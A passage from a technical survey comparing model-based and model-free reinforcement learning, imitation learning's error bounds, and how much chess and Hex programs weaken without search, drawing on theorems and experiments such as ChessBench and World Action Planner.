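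Each task works like a combination lock. Suppose the code has 20 digits, each either −1 or +1. The learner enters the digits one at a time, and the lock then checks them all. Correct digits stay on the display and wrong digits change to 2. The learner gets a reward of 1 if the display shows no 2s, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows from the start how these locks work, but not the code.

A model-based learner can open the lock by its second attempt. The first attempt marks every wrong digit with a 2, and each digit has only two possible values, so the learner can correct them all.

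Sun and colleagues define a model-free learner as one that has a set of candidate functions, such as possible value functions or policies, and gets information about a situation only through the numbers these functions assign to the available actions. For the lock, the candidates are the best value functions and policies for each of the 1,048,576 possible codes. After a failed attempt, every candidate value function gives the display a value of 0, because a display with any 2 in it earns no reward. The learner gets the same list of zeros whichever digits were wrong. It can rule out only the code it just tried, so it needs about half a million attempts on average.

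The proof compares this lock with one that changes all the digits to 2 after any mistake. No learner can do better than guessing on the second lock, because a failed attempt doesn't show which digits were wrong. The model-free learner sees the same numbers from both locks, so it must behave the same way with both and can do no better than guessing on the first.

The guarantee for model-based learning applies beyond locks, to any world whose state splits into parts that each depend on only a few others, provided the learner knows which parts affect which. The guarantee is polynomial but very loose. For a 20-digit lock it comes to about 10¹⁷ attempts, ignoring constant factors, which is far more than guessing would take, and it drops below the exponential only at around 70 digits. The lock example therefore gives a better idea of the real advantage than the general formula does.

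Sun and colleagues' general algorithm has no obvious efficient implementation, because it has to search through all the models that still fit the data. Saving experience this way might therefore take a lot of computing time.

### How much depends on the definition

One objection is that the model-free learner does worse because it isn't allowed to see the display. A neural network that received the whole display as input could notice which digits had changed. Sun and colleagues show that the learner no longer needs exponentially many attempts if it has a larger set of candidate functions, including some that check whether a particular position shows a particular symbol. It can then reconstruct the display and needs only a few attempts. For 20 digits, the larger set comes from 61 times as many candidate models.

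In small finite worlds, the definition does not restrict the learner. If the candidates include every possible value function, the learner can always work out the exact state from their outputs. So the exponential result does not contradict the existence of efficient model-free algorithms for small worlds.

The theorem still identifies a plausible weakness of learning from reward alone. A learner that predicts only reward doesn't need to distinguish between two displays that are both worth nothing, even though the difference between them reveals the code. Predicting the whole display requires keeping that information. Model-free learners can avoid the weakness by keeping the information too, but the one that opens the lock quickly does so by working out which digits were wrong and correcting them. It meets the formal definition of model-free but relies on knowledge of how the lock works.

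The comparison also depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the correct answer is among the learner's candidates. A model-based learner's candidates must include the true model of the world, while a model-free learner's need only include the right value function or policy. The assumption about models is stronger, because a learner can compute the right values from the true model but generally can't recover the model from the values. For example, a robot's policy can ignore a television in the room, but a complete model of the room has to predict the programme. Sun and colleagues note that model-based learning can need more data because its set of candidates is larger.

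Small errors in the model can also undermine the guarantees, especially over long horizons. In the setting with K features, Wang and colleagues allow for outcome probabilities that differ from the closest model of the assumed form by a total of ξ for any action. The guaranteed limit on the policy's loss then rises by 22ξ/(1 − γ)², which is 220,000ξ when γ is 0.99. Since no state can be worth more than 100, the limit exceeds any possible loss once ξ is above about 1/2,200. The actual loss may be much smaller.

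Learning can be slow even when the true model is among the candidates. Sun and colleagues describe another family of tasks in which one sequence of actions raises the chance of a reward slightly above one half, and a wrong sequence gives no hint about the right one. Every learner needs exponentially many attempts at these tasks, with or without a model. Learning a model helps with the lock because the digits behave independently and the display shows what happened to each one.

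### Generalising from parts

The same advantage can arise in ordinary environments with many separate parts, such as the building with 20 doors. A model-free learner can store its experience and train on it repeatedly, a technique called *experience replay*. But the stored experience contains only combinations of open and locked doors that the robot has encountered. If a model has learned that using the key on door 7 changes only door 7, it can generate realistic experience for combinations the robot has never seen.

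Value functions can generalise too, so a model isn't obviously better. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) proves that learning a model first can rule out more of the possible value functions than fitting a value function directly to the same data. The lock is an extreme case. A failed attempt shows a value learner only that one code is worth nothing, which leaves over a million possibilities, while a learner that fits a model is left with one. In the paper's experiments, model-generated experience also helped more than replay alone in environments with many combinations of separable parts.

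How much learning a model helps depends on whether the learner knows or can discover how the world divides into parts. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) tested learners on 15 configurations of a small simulated office, where rewards depended on what the robot had done earlier. The model-based algorithms R-Max and QR-Max consistently needed far fewer steps than the model-free ones to reach optimal behaviour. Telling the model-based learners how the reward depended on past events cut the number of steps by a further factor of 10 to 50. Without that information, QR-Max still learned roughly ten times faster than R-Max, because it learned how the office worked once and reused this knowledge at every stage of the task.

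The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having a model. R-Max is designed to try actions it hasn't tried enough, so part of its advantage over Q-learning may come from better exploration. The large gains from knowing the task's structure also suggest that a model-free learner given that structure could sometimes beat a model-based learner without it.

### Using a model only during training

These comparisons concern learning, and the model-based learners can do all their planning before they act. In a small finite world, the model-based method produces a table of actions. For the linear quadratic regulator, it produces a matrix that converts measurements into inputs, as policy gradient does. For the lock, it produces a list of 20 digits. The developer can delete the model once training is over.

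A developer who bans a system from searching when it acts can therefore still avoid the extra data requirements of model-free learning by using a learned model during training. If the developer rules out learned models in training too, there may be other ways to save experience. For example, a single recording of somebody opening the lock would give a model-free learner the code without any guessing.

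## What is lost by learning only from demonstrations?

A recording of an expert can save a learner most of its exploring, as with the combination lock. But a system that is only allowed to imitate never sees a reward, so it can't tell a good action from a bad one except by whether the expert took it. It may need very many recordings to match the expert, and it may never outperform the expert however many it gets.

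The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*. The designer collects pairs of situations and expert actions, and trains a network to predict the action from the situation, as one would train a network to label photographs. But a robot's mistake changes what it sees next, which doesn't happen when a network mislabels a photograph.

### One mistake leads to another

Suppose all the recordings of the grid robot follow the same route, and the copy once turns left where the expert turned right. It is now in a cell that appears in none of the recordings. Its training gives it little guidance there, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further from the expert's route. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

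Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the horizon. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version of the argument. A task lasts H steps, and each correct step earns one point. In the situations that the expert encounters, the copy picks a wrong action with probability p. In the worst case the copy is lost for good after its first mistake and earns nothing more. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹, and it costs the H − t + 1 points still available. The expected loss is therefore

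pH + p(1 − p)(H − 1) + p(1 − p)²(H − 2) + … + p(1 − p)ᴴ⁻¹.

When mistakes are rare, this is roughly p times the sum of the numbers from 1 to H, or about pH²/2. The table shows what happens when the copy makes one mistake in a thousand steps.

| Steps in the task | Points lost if the first mistake ends the run | Points lost if each mistake costs one point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
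| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

A copy that looks nearly perfect on a short task can thus lose over a third of the points on a long one. The size of the loss depends largely on whether the copy can recover from a mistake. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proved that the loss is at most upH, where u is the most that one mistake would lose if the expert took over immediately afterwards. A wrong move in an open grid loses two steps, one out and one back, while a wrong move on a cliff path could lose all the remaining points.

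For this better bound, p must be the error rate in the situations the copy reaches, so the copy needs training in those situations. An algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") provides this training. The copy controls the robot, and the expert notes what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The designer adds these notes to the data, retrains the copy and repeats the process. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program. DAgger is still imitation because it uses no reward, but it needs an expert who stays available and a place where a half-trained copy can safely make mistakes.

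### How many recordings are enough

A bound that takes p as given doesn't determine how much experience imitation needs, because a few recordings might be enough to make p tiny. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's own worst-case example, cloning matches the expert after a single recording.

They therefore proved that in a finite world with S states and tasks of H steps, no imitation learner with N recordings can guarantee a loss smaller than about SH²/N. The hard tasks contain states rare enough to be missing from the recordings. When the learner reaches one, the recordings don't show what the expert would do there or where any action leads. With 100 states, keeping the loss down to one point takes on the order of 10,000 recordings for a 10-step task and a million for a 100-step task.

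The bound holds even if the learner can act for itself and ask the expert for advice, so DAgger can't improve on it in the worst case. Knowing the rules of the world does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm that copies the expert wherever the recordings show what to do. Elsewhere, it uses the rules to choose actions that reach each state about as often as the expert did. If the expert never acts at random, the algorithm's loss is at most about SH¹·⁵/N, so for 100 steps it needs about a tenth as many recordings to guarantee the same loss. Some of the apparent inefficiency of imitation therefore comes from having no world model.

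The penalty's quadratic growth with the horizon also depends on the assumption that the expert in these hard tasks may follow a different rule at every step, so a recording shows each rule in use only once. Most neural networks apply one rule throughout, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this can remove the quadratic penalty.

Their method is ordinary cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, the usual training objective for language models. For each recorded action, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy assigned to it. The penalties for a recording add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the training fits entire runs and not just separate steps. The proof considers the chance that the copy and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. Until they first disagree, they have done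 the same things, so this chance is the same whether the copy or the expert is choosing the actions. The copy's error rate on whole recordings therefore carries over to its own runs with no extra factor for the horizon.

Suppose the total reward is between 0 and R, the learner chooses among M candidate policies that include the expert's, and the expert never acts at random. With n recordings and probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

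8R log(2M/δ) / n.

The standard analysis of cloning has an extra factor of H, the number of steps. Without that factor, the loss grows in proportion to R, the total available reward. If every step can earn a point, R equals H, so the loss grows in proportion to H but stays the same share of the available reward. A developer then needs no more recordings for a long task than for a short one, as long as the expert's rule is no more complicated.

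The term log M measures how complicated the rule might be. For the grid robot, with 36 states and five actions, it is about 58 if one table serves for every step and about 750 if each of the 13 steps has its own table. Using separate tables restores the missing factor of H, so the result is consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues.

Foster and colleagues also proved that online imitation, in which the learner acts and consults the expert, can't generally do better without further assumptions. In some tasks with only two states and two candidate policies, every method loses at least about H/n, even if mistakes are recoverable and the learner knows the environment's rules. Online methods still help in particular cases, such as when the expert uses a separate rule for each step. They also help when a state that the expert never visits would reveal which policy the expert is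 following, because a learner that deliberately goes there can identify the policy very quickly.

In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the copy's loss stayed flat or fell slightly as the task got longer, with rewards scaled to keep the expert's total constant. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the loss rose with length, apparently because longer strings needed a more complex expert.

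These experiments gave the copy the same network architecture as the expert, so a perfect copy was always possible. A network probably can't copy a human driver exactly. If even the best available copy errs with probability p per step, the loss from standard cloning can again include a term of order pH². If the expert acts at random, matching it can also take a number of recordings proportional to H², unless mistakes are recoverable.

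### Actions that can't be copied exactly

The guarantee also assumes that the copy usually chooses exactly the same action as the expert. That is feasible for chess moves or words, but a copied steering angle will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

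They chose systems that look easy to control. If something pushes the system off course, the effect fades exponentially, both when the expert is steering and when nobody is. The expert's policy is smooth and involves no randomness. Even so, among these systems there are some where any learner that produces a similarly simple policy from recordings alone has an error of at least

constant × 1.05ᴴ × (error in predicting the expert's actions),

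up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the prediction error falls in proportion to the number of recordings, the learner needs twice as many recordings for every 14 extra steps.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The recordings don't contain enough information for the learner to tell which system it is controlling. Each expert's corrections keep its own system steady but would make the other unstable, so a learner that copies the wrong expert's corrections amplifies its errors. Doing nothing would be stable, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. A learner that knew the system's rules could avoid the problem by rejecting every policy that made the system unstable, though this might take a lot of computation.

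Telling the learner the reward doesn't help here, because the lower bound also covers offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data and rewards without further trials. In this case the exponential loss comes from being unable to test the policy.

More complicated policies can avoid the bound, and roboticists already use some of them. *Action chunking* commits the robot to several actions at a time. *Diffusion policies* generate actions at random, with a spread that can vary with the situation. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard systems, plain cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Sending no control signal caused larger errors at first but eventually smaller ones than any learned policy. Plain cloning can also avoid the problem if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough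 range of nearby states. But if the system is unstable, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from recordings.

The walking figure that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, but its copy showed no such growth. Exponential growth is therefore possible in control tasks, but it doesn't happen in all of them.

### Many tasks in one world

A robot that imitates demonstrations might need new recordings for each task, while one with a world model can reuse the model. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) analyses this difference for C tasks that share states and rules and differ only in what earns a reward. The imitator divides K expert recordings among the tasks. The planner gets no recordings, but it explores for K episodes and is given the reward function of every task.

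The imitator has K/C recordings per task on average. In the hard examples, the chance of starting in a state that the recordings for that task missed is about S divided by this number, or SC/K. The imitator must then guess, and it can lose a point at each of the H steps. Its average loss is therefore around HSC/K, and getting the loss down to ε takes at least on the order of

HSC / ε recordings.

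The planner's exploration teaches it about the rules, which are the same for every task. An existing theorem guarantees that it reaches a loss of ε on all of them after about

H⁵S²A / ε² episodes,

where A is the number of actions. C doesn't appear in this formula. Dividing both expressions by HS/ε shows that the planner's requirement is smaller when

C > H⁴SA / ε.

For 10 steps, 100 states, four actions and a permitted loss of one point out of ten, the crossover is at 10,000 × 100 × 4, or four million tasks. At that point both learners need about four billion episodes.

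These numbers ignore constants and logarithms. The imitator's requirement is a lower bound, but the planner's is an upper bound that may be far too pessimistic, so planning could start to need less data than imitation with many fewer tasks. Zhang and colleagues say imitation is the better choice when there are only a few tasks. For a single task of the same size, the earlier bound on cloning gives about 10,000 recordings, while the planner's guarantee still requires four billion episodes.

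The hard examples also show where the planner's advantage comes from. The robot stays in its starting state whatever it does, so there are no consequences to predict, and it earns a point whenever it takes the one right action for that state and task. The planner succeeds because its reward function already specifies the right action for every state, while the imitator has to find each one in a recording. Zhang and colleagues note that telling the imitator the rules wouldn't help. If the planner had to learn each task's reward separately, it would need as many episodes as the imitator. So the theorem measures the value of being able to score a new task and doesn't prove that planning beats imitation when both have the same information.

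Zhang and colleagues also analysed a setting where neither learner knows the rewards but both know numerical features of each task. The rewards depend on these features in a simple way, but the best action can switch back and forth many times as the features change. A policy that scores actions with too simple a formula can't represent all the switches, however many demonstrations it learns from. A planner can learn the simple reward formula and use it to work out the best action when it gets the task. The theorem shows this disadvantage only for such simple policies, and a larger network might represent the switches.

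### Robots that preview their actions

Zhang and colleagues built World Action Planner, a robot system that relies on being able to score new tasks. A general-purpose model that handles images and text proposes a movement, and a world model generates a short video of the likely result. The first model checks the video for problems such as a collision and adjusts the movement. It then compares videos of several similar movements before the robot moves.

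They compared it with two large imitation-trained policies, π0.5 and Cosmos Policy. As a control, they ran the same general-purpose model without the videos, so the robot carried out the model's first proposal directly. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | Control without videos | World Action Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 9.6 | 2.4 | 42.0 | 72.0 |
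| Familiar tasks, objects moved | 1.7 | 0.0 | 37.7 | 82.0 |
| New tasks in simulation | 10.0 | 2.0 | 40.0 | 78.0 |
| New tasks on a real robot arm | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 65.0 |

The three simulated tests covered five, six and two tasks, with 50 trials per task. The test on the real arm covered two tasks, with 20 trials per task.

The comparison with the control is the most informative because it isolates the effect of previewing and revising actions, which was between 30 and 55 percentage points. The larger gap between the planner and the imitators also reflects the general-purpose model's broad knowledge. In the first two tests, the planner itself relied partly on imitation. It used a small cloned policy for actions such as grasping, and used planning to bring the arm to a position where that policy would work.

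When the objects moved, the imitators failed, often by reaching for where the target had been during training and grasping empty space or a different object. The planner's small policy couldn't do these tasks alone either. It had only five demonstrations per task, against 40 to 50 for the large policies, but it could still grasp an object once the planner had moved the arm to the right place.

The new tasks were harder for imitation because there were no expert demonstrations to copy. On the real arm, every system that learned from the robot's data had the same ten failed attempts at putting a can in a basket, so a system that cloned them would learn to fail. The world model could still learn from them what happens when a can hits the rim, and the planner used this to lift the can higher. This is a practical advantage of learning a model, because failed attempts are usually easier to collect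 than expert demonstrations.

The planner succeeded, but it was slow. Checking and correcting the main movement took about 30 seconds, and comparing the alternatives could take another two or three minutes. The system planned only at the start of each subtask because stopping to plan at every step would have been impractical.

### When a copy can outdo its demonstrators

The theoretical guarantees for imitation compare the copy with its expert, which may be far from the best possible. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can be any policy at all. More demonstrations bring the copy's performance closer to the expert's, but the bounds don't guarantee that the copy will surpass the expert. It still can in some circumstances, even without a reward.

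One way a copy can outperform its demonstrators is by averaging out their errors. Suppose many demonstrators attempt the key-and-door puzzle, and at each step they choose the right action 60 per cent of the time and each of the four wrong ones 10 per cent of the time. The chance that a demonstrator gets 13 steps in a row right is 0.6¹³, or about one in 770. A copy that chooses actions in the same proportions makes just as many mistakes, but one that always takes the most common action gets every step right.

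Copying what most demonstrators do removes their mistakes only if they make different ones. If 60 per cent of them take the same unnecessary detour, the copy will always take it and will do worse than the average demonstrator. Nothing in the recordings marks the detour as a mistake, but a reward would, which is one reason to use reinforcement learning after imitation.

A reactive policy trained on demonstrations can also combine skills that no single demonstrator has in full. If one person shows how to fetch the key and carry it to the door, and another shows how to get from the door to the goal, a policy trained on both recordings can solve the whole puzzle. The first recording has to end in the state where the second begins, or in one similar enough that the network treats the two alike.

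The π0.5 robot policy succeeded in 95.8 per cent of trials on the kinds of single tasks it had trained on. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on two such tasks in a row, it often finished the first and then stopped moving, because no demonstration showed how to get from the end of one task to the start of the other. It succeeded in 44 per cent of trials on putting a bowl in a drawer and then closing the drawer, perhaps because the arm was already close to the drawer, but in only 0 to 4 per cent on the other four pairs. A planner can work out the missing movement.

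Averaging and combining both rely on good actions that have already been demonstrated. If every demonstrator walks round a wall that has an unmarked door in it, nothing in the demonstrations would lead the copy to try the door. It might do so by accident, but without a reward or other score for the result, it couldn't identify the door as a shortcut. A demonstrator may also have found good actions through a long search that the copy has no time to repeat. This happens in amortised planning, for example when a network learns chess from the moves of a program that searches ahead.

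## How much weaker do game-playing programs get without search?

Chess makes it relatively easy to isolate how much a program's strength depends on search. Programmers can supply the exact rules, so errors in a learned world model don't affect the comparison. Some programs can also run the same neural network with or without search, which keeps training, data and network size the same.

### Tree search and the Elo scale

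AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, use a network with two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each legal move, and the value output estimates who will win. Without search, either program can play the most probable move.

With *Monte Carlo tree search*, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. At each position in the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest

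Q + cP√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has already tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected moves. After 100 visits with c at 1.5, a move with a probability of 10 per cent and 4 tries gets a bonus of 0.3, while a move with a probability of 60 per cent and 90 tries gets 0.1. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the way there. In the end it plays the move it has tried most often.

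*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network whose most probable move wins a pawn. Search may find a dangerous reply, which lowers the move's estimated value (Q) and directs later simulations to a safer move.

The *Elo* scale measures playing strength. A player with a rating d points above the opponent's has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half, of

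1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with a 100-point Elo lead has an expected score of 64 per cent, and a 400-point lead raises that to 91 per cent. Elo measures only the differences between players' ratings, so ratings from separate tournaments are comparable only if they are set against a common reference point.

### Switching search off

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the ChessBench dataset, includes a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs.

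| Program | Policy output only | Value output only | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's policy without search is 566 Elo points weaker than the same network with search, so its expected score against the searching version is about 4 per cent. For AlphaZero the gap is 693 points, which gives an expected score of about 2 per cent.

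The value-only programs look one move ahead. They try every legal move and choose the one that leads to the best-valued position. This recovers 126 of Leela's 566 points and 215 of AlphaZero's 693, and the rest comes from searching deeper.

Leela took about 4 milliseconds per move with its policy alone and 116 with 400 simulations, so the stronger play took about 27 times as long.

This comparison may overstate how much a ban on search would weaken game-playing programs. Engine developers design their networks to be fast and to work with search, and a network designed to play without search might do better. Ruoss and colleagues built one to test this.

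### A network that learns from a searching engine

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" used 10 million games from the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, were then trained to predict these estimates from the position and the move. This is amortised planning, with Stockfish doing the search in advance.

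The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2299 in the tournament, while Stockfish, with the settings used to label the training data, reached 2711. That 412-point gap implies an expected score of about 9 per cent for the network against Stockfish. Memorising positions can't explain the network's strength, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. A network with 136 million parameters reached 2259, so doubling the size gained only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues were unsure whether more scaling would close the gap.

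Without a plan, the network can fail to win a game from an easily won position. Many moves in such a position have a predicted chance of winning near 100 per cent, so the network may start one winning line, switch to another on the next turn, and eventually draw. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five looked almost certain to win, so the rating of 2299 includes a little help from search.

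The same network earned a much higher rating, 2895, in fast "blitz" games against people on Lichess. This doesn't show that it is stronger than its teacher, Stockfish, because Stockfish's 2711 is a tournament rating, and those are anchored to the network's 2299 against Lichess bots. People and bots on the site rarely play each other, so their ratings may be on different scales. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that people resign when they are losing, even though the network might have failed to finish the win, and that bots punish its tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks grandmasters, partly because nobody has tested them in slow games, where people have much more time to think.

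### Who did the searching?

Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each label, so producing the training data took about 24 years of computing time on a single processor. Once trained, the network takes about 57 milliseconds to choose a move, compared with 1.5 seconds for Stockfish at the same settings.

This saves computation overall only if the network plays enough games. Stockfish searched about 530 million positions to make the labels, so the network has to choose roughly that many moves before it saves as much search as the labelling used. At 40 moves per game, that is about 13 million games, or more if the computation used to train the network is included. A popular chess website could reach that number, but someone who wanted to analyse a few games would do better to run Stockfish.

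The program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times per turn, and compares the predicted results. This is a shallow form of planning, even though the program never works out the opponent's replies, so the network is not the simplest kind of reactive policy either.

Ruoss and colleagues compared this *action-value* method with two others, using smaller networks of 9 million parameters. A *state-value* network estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the program applies it to the position each legal move would lead to. A behaviour-cloning network predicts Stockfish's best move directly, so it runs only once per move. The table gives ratings relative to behaviour cloning.

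| What the network predicts | Same number of games | Same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | +492 | +252 |
| State values | +257 | +264 |
| Best move (behaviour cloning) | 0 | 0 |

Each position has many legal moves, so a given set of games provides about 30 times as many action-value labels as state-value or cloning labels. With equal numbers of labels, action values have no advantage over state values, but cloning is still about 250 points behind, which corresponds to an expected score of just under 20 per cent.

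The simplest reactive policy thus seems to have a further disadvantage, but some of it probably comes from the labels. A label that gives only the best move doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or a blunder. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that cloning would largely catch up if the network learned Stockfish's preferences among all the moves.

Results from the Leela project are consistent with this. Leela's policy learns the share of search simulations that went to each move, which is more informative than the best move alone. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) rates a recent Leela network at 2374 when it plays its most probable move and 2466 when it scores every legal move, a gap of only 92 points. The network and training data differ from those in ChessBench, so the comparison is only suggestive.

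### More training or more search

A developer can make a game-playing program stronger by using more computation for training or for search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how well one substitutes for the other in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method and tested some of them with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

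In Hex on a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much during play. This trade-off continues until the search tree contains only one position, which means no search is left. At this rate, cutting the computation per move by a factor of 64 takes about 34 times as much training. The training needed to replace search in Hex therefore grows a little more slowly than the amount of search removed, and far more slowly than the exponential growth in the worst-case theorems.

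Training more in order to search less saves computation only if the program plays enough. Suppose training takes T units of computation and all the program's future play would take P. Training ten times as much adds 9T and saves 14/15 of P, so it reduces the total only if P is more than about 9.6 times T.

Jones was surprised that computation during training and computation during play could replace each other so easily, because he had expected improving play through search to take much less computation than improving it through training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move only for the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions it might meet. Training takes more computation, but it helps with every later move.

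The exchange rate doesn't measure how much efficiency a system loses by never planning, because Jones's networks all learned from games played with search. For some games, search may not be needed even in training. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained networks without search on five board games, including a small version of chess and nine-by-nine Go. Their method trained networks up to four times as efficiently as existing methods. It is unclear whether that advantage would hold in full-sized chess.

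Extra training may also not substitute for as much search in chess as it does in Hex. Braun trained a small network (6.3 million parameters) for two and a half days and tested it with different amounts of search.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

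Search adds 1,593 points in total, though with diminishing returns. Braun expects more training of the same kind to add only tens of points, because the network's progress had levelled off. A larger network or a different training method might add more.

Search can also make up for a smaller network. Braun trained a version with about a thirteenth as many parameters. With 10,000 simulations per move, it reached 2697, over 1,000 points above the full network without search.

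### Searchless play since ChessBench

Better network designs have greatly reduced the computation needed for searchless play. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a Leela network that represents the relationships between squares in a way that suits how chess pieces move. It reached a rating of 2347 by playing its most probable move, using about a thirtieth as much computation per move as the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network.

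The 2026 network has the highest of these searchless ratings, at 2466. All of them use the ChessBench network's 2299 as their anchor. The 2026 network is still about 390 points below the older Leela network with 400 simulations, which implies an expected score of around 10 per cent against it. The gap has not clearly been shrinking, since Monroe and colleagues found that the new design also added over 100 points to the full engine with search. The strongest engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026, on a different scale.

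The skill of these searchless networks also comes from earlier search. Monroe and Chalmers trained theirs on 500 million games that Leela had played against itself. Each game had about 200 positions, and Leela examined about 600 positions per move, for a total of roughly 60 trillion evaluations.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the 2026 network by training it specifically to play without search. Because the network had learned from positions that a searching program reaches rather than those it reaches itself, they had it play against itself without search and learn from the results. The best version gained only about 17 points, and even that may be an overestimate because it was the best of many.

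Their tests also show that the original network fails more often on longer puzzles. It solved 99.9 per cent of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 92.6 per cent with a mate in three and 58 per cent with a mate in five. The drop comes mainly from the network having more trouble finding the right move when the checkmate is further away, which is where search should help most. Longer puzzles also offer more chances to make a mistake, but if all five moves were as easy as a mate in one, the network would still solve 99.7 per cent of the mate-in-five puzzles.

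Training directly on puzzles raised the network's accuracy on a general set of puzzles from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent but made it 258 points weaker in whole games.

Networks that don't search can beat programs that do if they are better trained. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that a program called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from search but took about 30 times as long per move. Two of the paper's own networks, run only once per move, still beat ChessLFM with search by the equivalent of 50 to 70 points. In Go, *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that the policy network of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, won 85 per cent of its games without search against Pachi, a strong program that searches. A network trained only to imitate human experts won 11 per cent, so reinforcement learning accounted for most of the AlphaGo network's success.

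### Language models that search

Chess programs usually search with rules that a programmer supplied. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) did without them by training a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on games written as text. The model can evaluate moves, list the legal ones and write out the position that follows a move, so it serves as policy, value function and world model.

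In *external search*, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model for every prediction. The model's chess rating was 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. With a gap of 286 points, the version without search would score about 16 per cent against the version with 2,000 simulations. These ratings are on a different scale, on which the ChessBench network gets 2926 instead of 2299. Search also helped in Connect Four and Hex, although in Hex a game engine supplied the rules.

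In *internal search*, the model writes out a small tree of moves and replies before choosing a move, much as a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps. Schultz and colleagues trained a model to do this using search trees with evaluations from Stockfish. It played better when it wrote larger trees, although the trees in these tests went at most two levels deep. A ban on external search programs would not stop such a model from searching in its own output. Even a single run of a network may involve some looking ahead, since researchers have found signs of this inside one of Leela's networks.

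### Tasks without a rulebook

The external-search results show that a planner can benefit from a learned model instead of supplied rules, but this model was exceptionally accurate, predicting the next position correctly in at least 99.6 per cent of cases, even on randomly generated boards. At that rate, if errors are independent, a 20-move simulation contains no errors 92 per cent of the time. With a model that was right 95 per cent of the time, that figure would fall to 36 per cent. Deep search could add less than it does in chess, or even mislead the program, in tasks where predictions are much less reliable, such as handling objects or negotiating with people.

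But searchless systems also depend on reliable simulators. The ChessBench network got its skill from billions of labels, which Stockfish could produce only because it had perfect rules and a clear definition of winning. Schultz and colleagues list the need for large amounts of game data and reliable engines as a limitation, and say that how to design good value functions for general conversation is an open question. Without a reliable simulator, both search and amortised planning become harder, so the gap between them could shrink or grow.

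Search also helps outside games like chess, where both players see everything. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that more computation during play has improved programs for games with hidden information and for Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language.

The size of the loss is harder to generalise from games to other tasks than its direction. In chess, an opponent can turn one mistake into a lost game, so a modest difference in the quality of moves can produce an expected score of 4 per cent. A delivery robot that takes a route 5 per cent longer than necessary arrives only a little later. Searchless systems may therefore come much closer to planners on tasks where small errors do little harm, and fall furthest behind where a single wrong step does serious harm and its consequences appear many steps later.

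## Does planning help agents that must learn how their world works?

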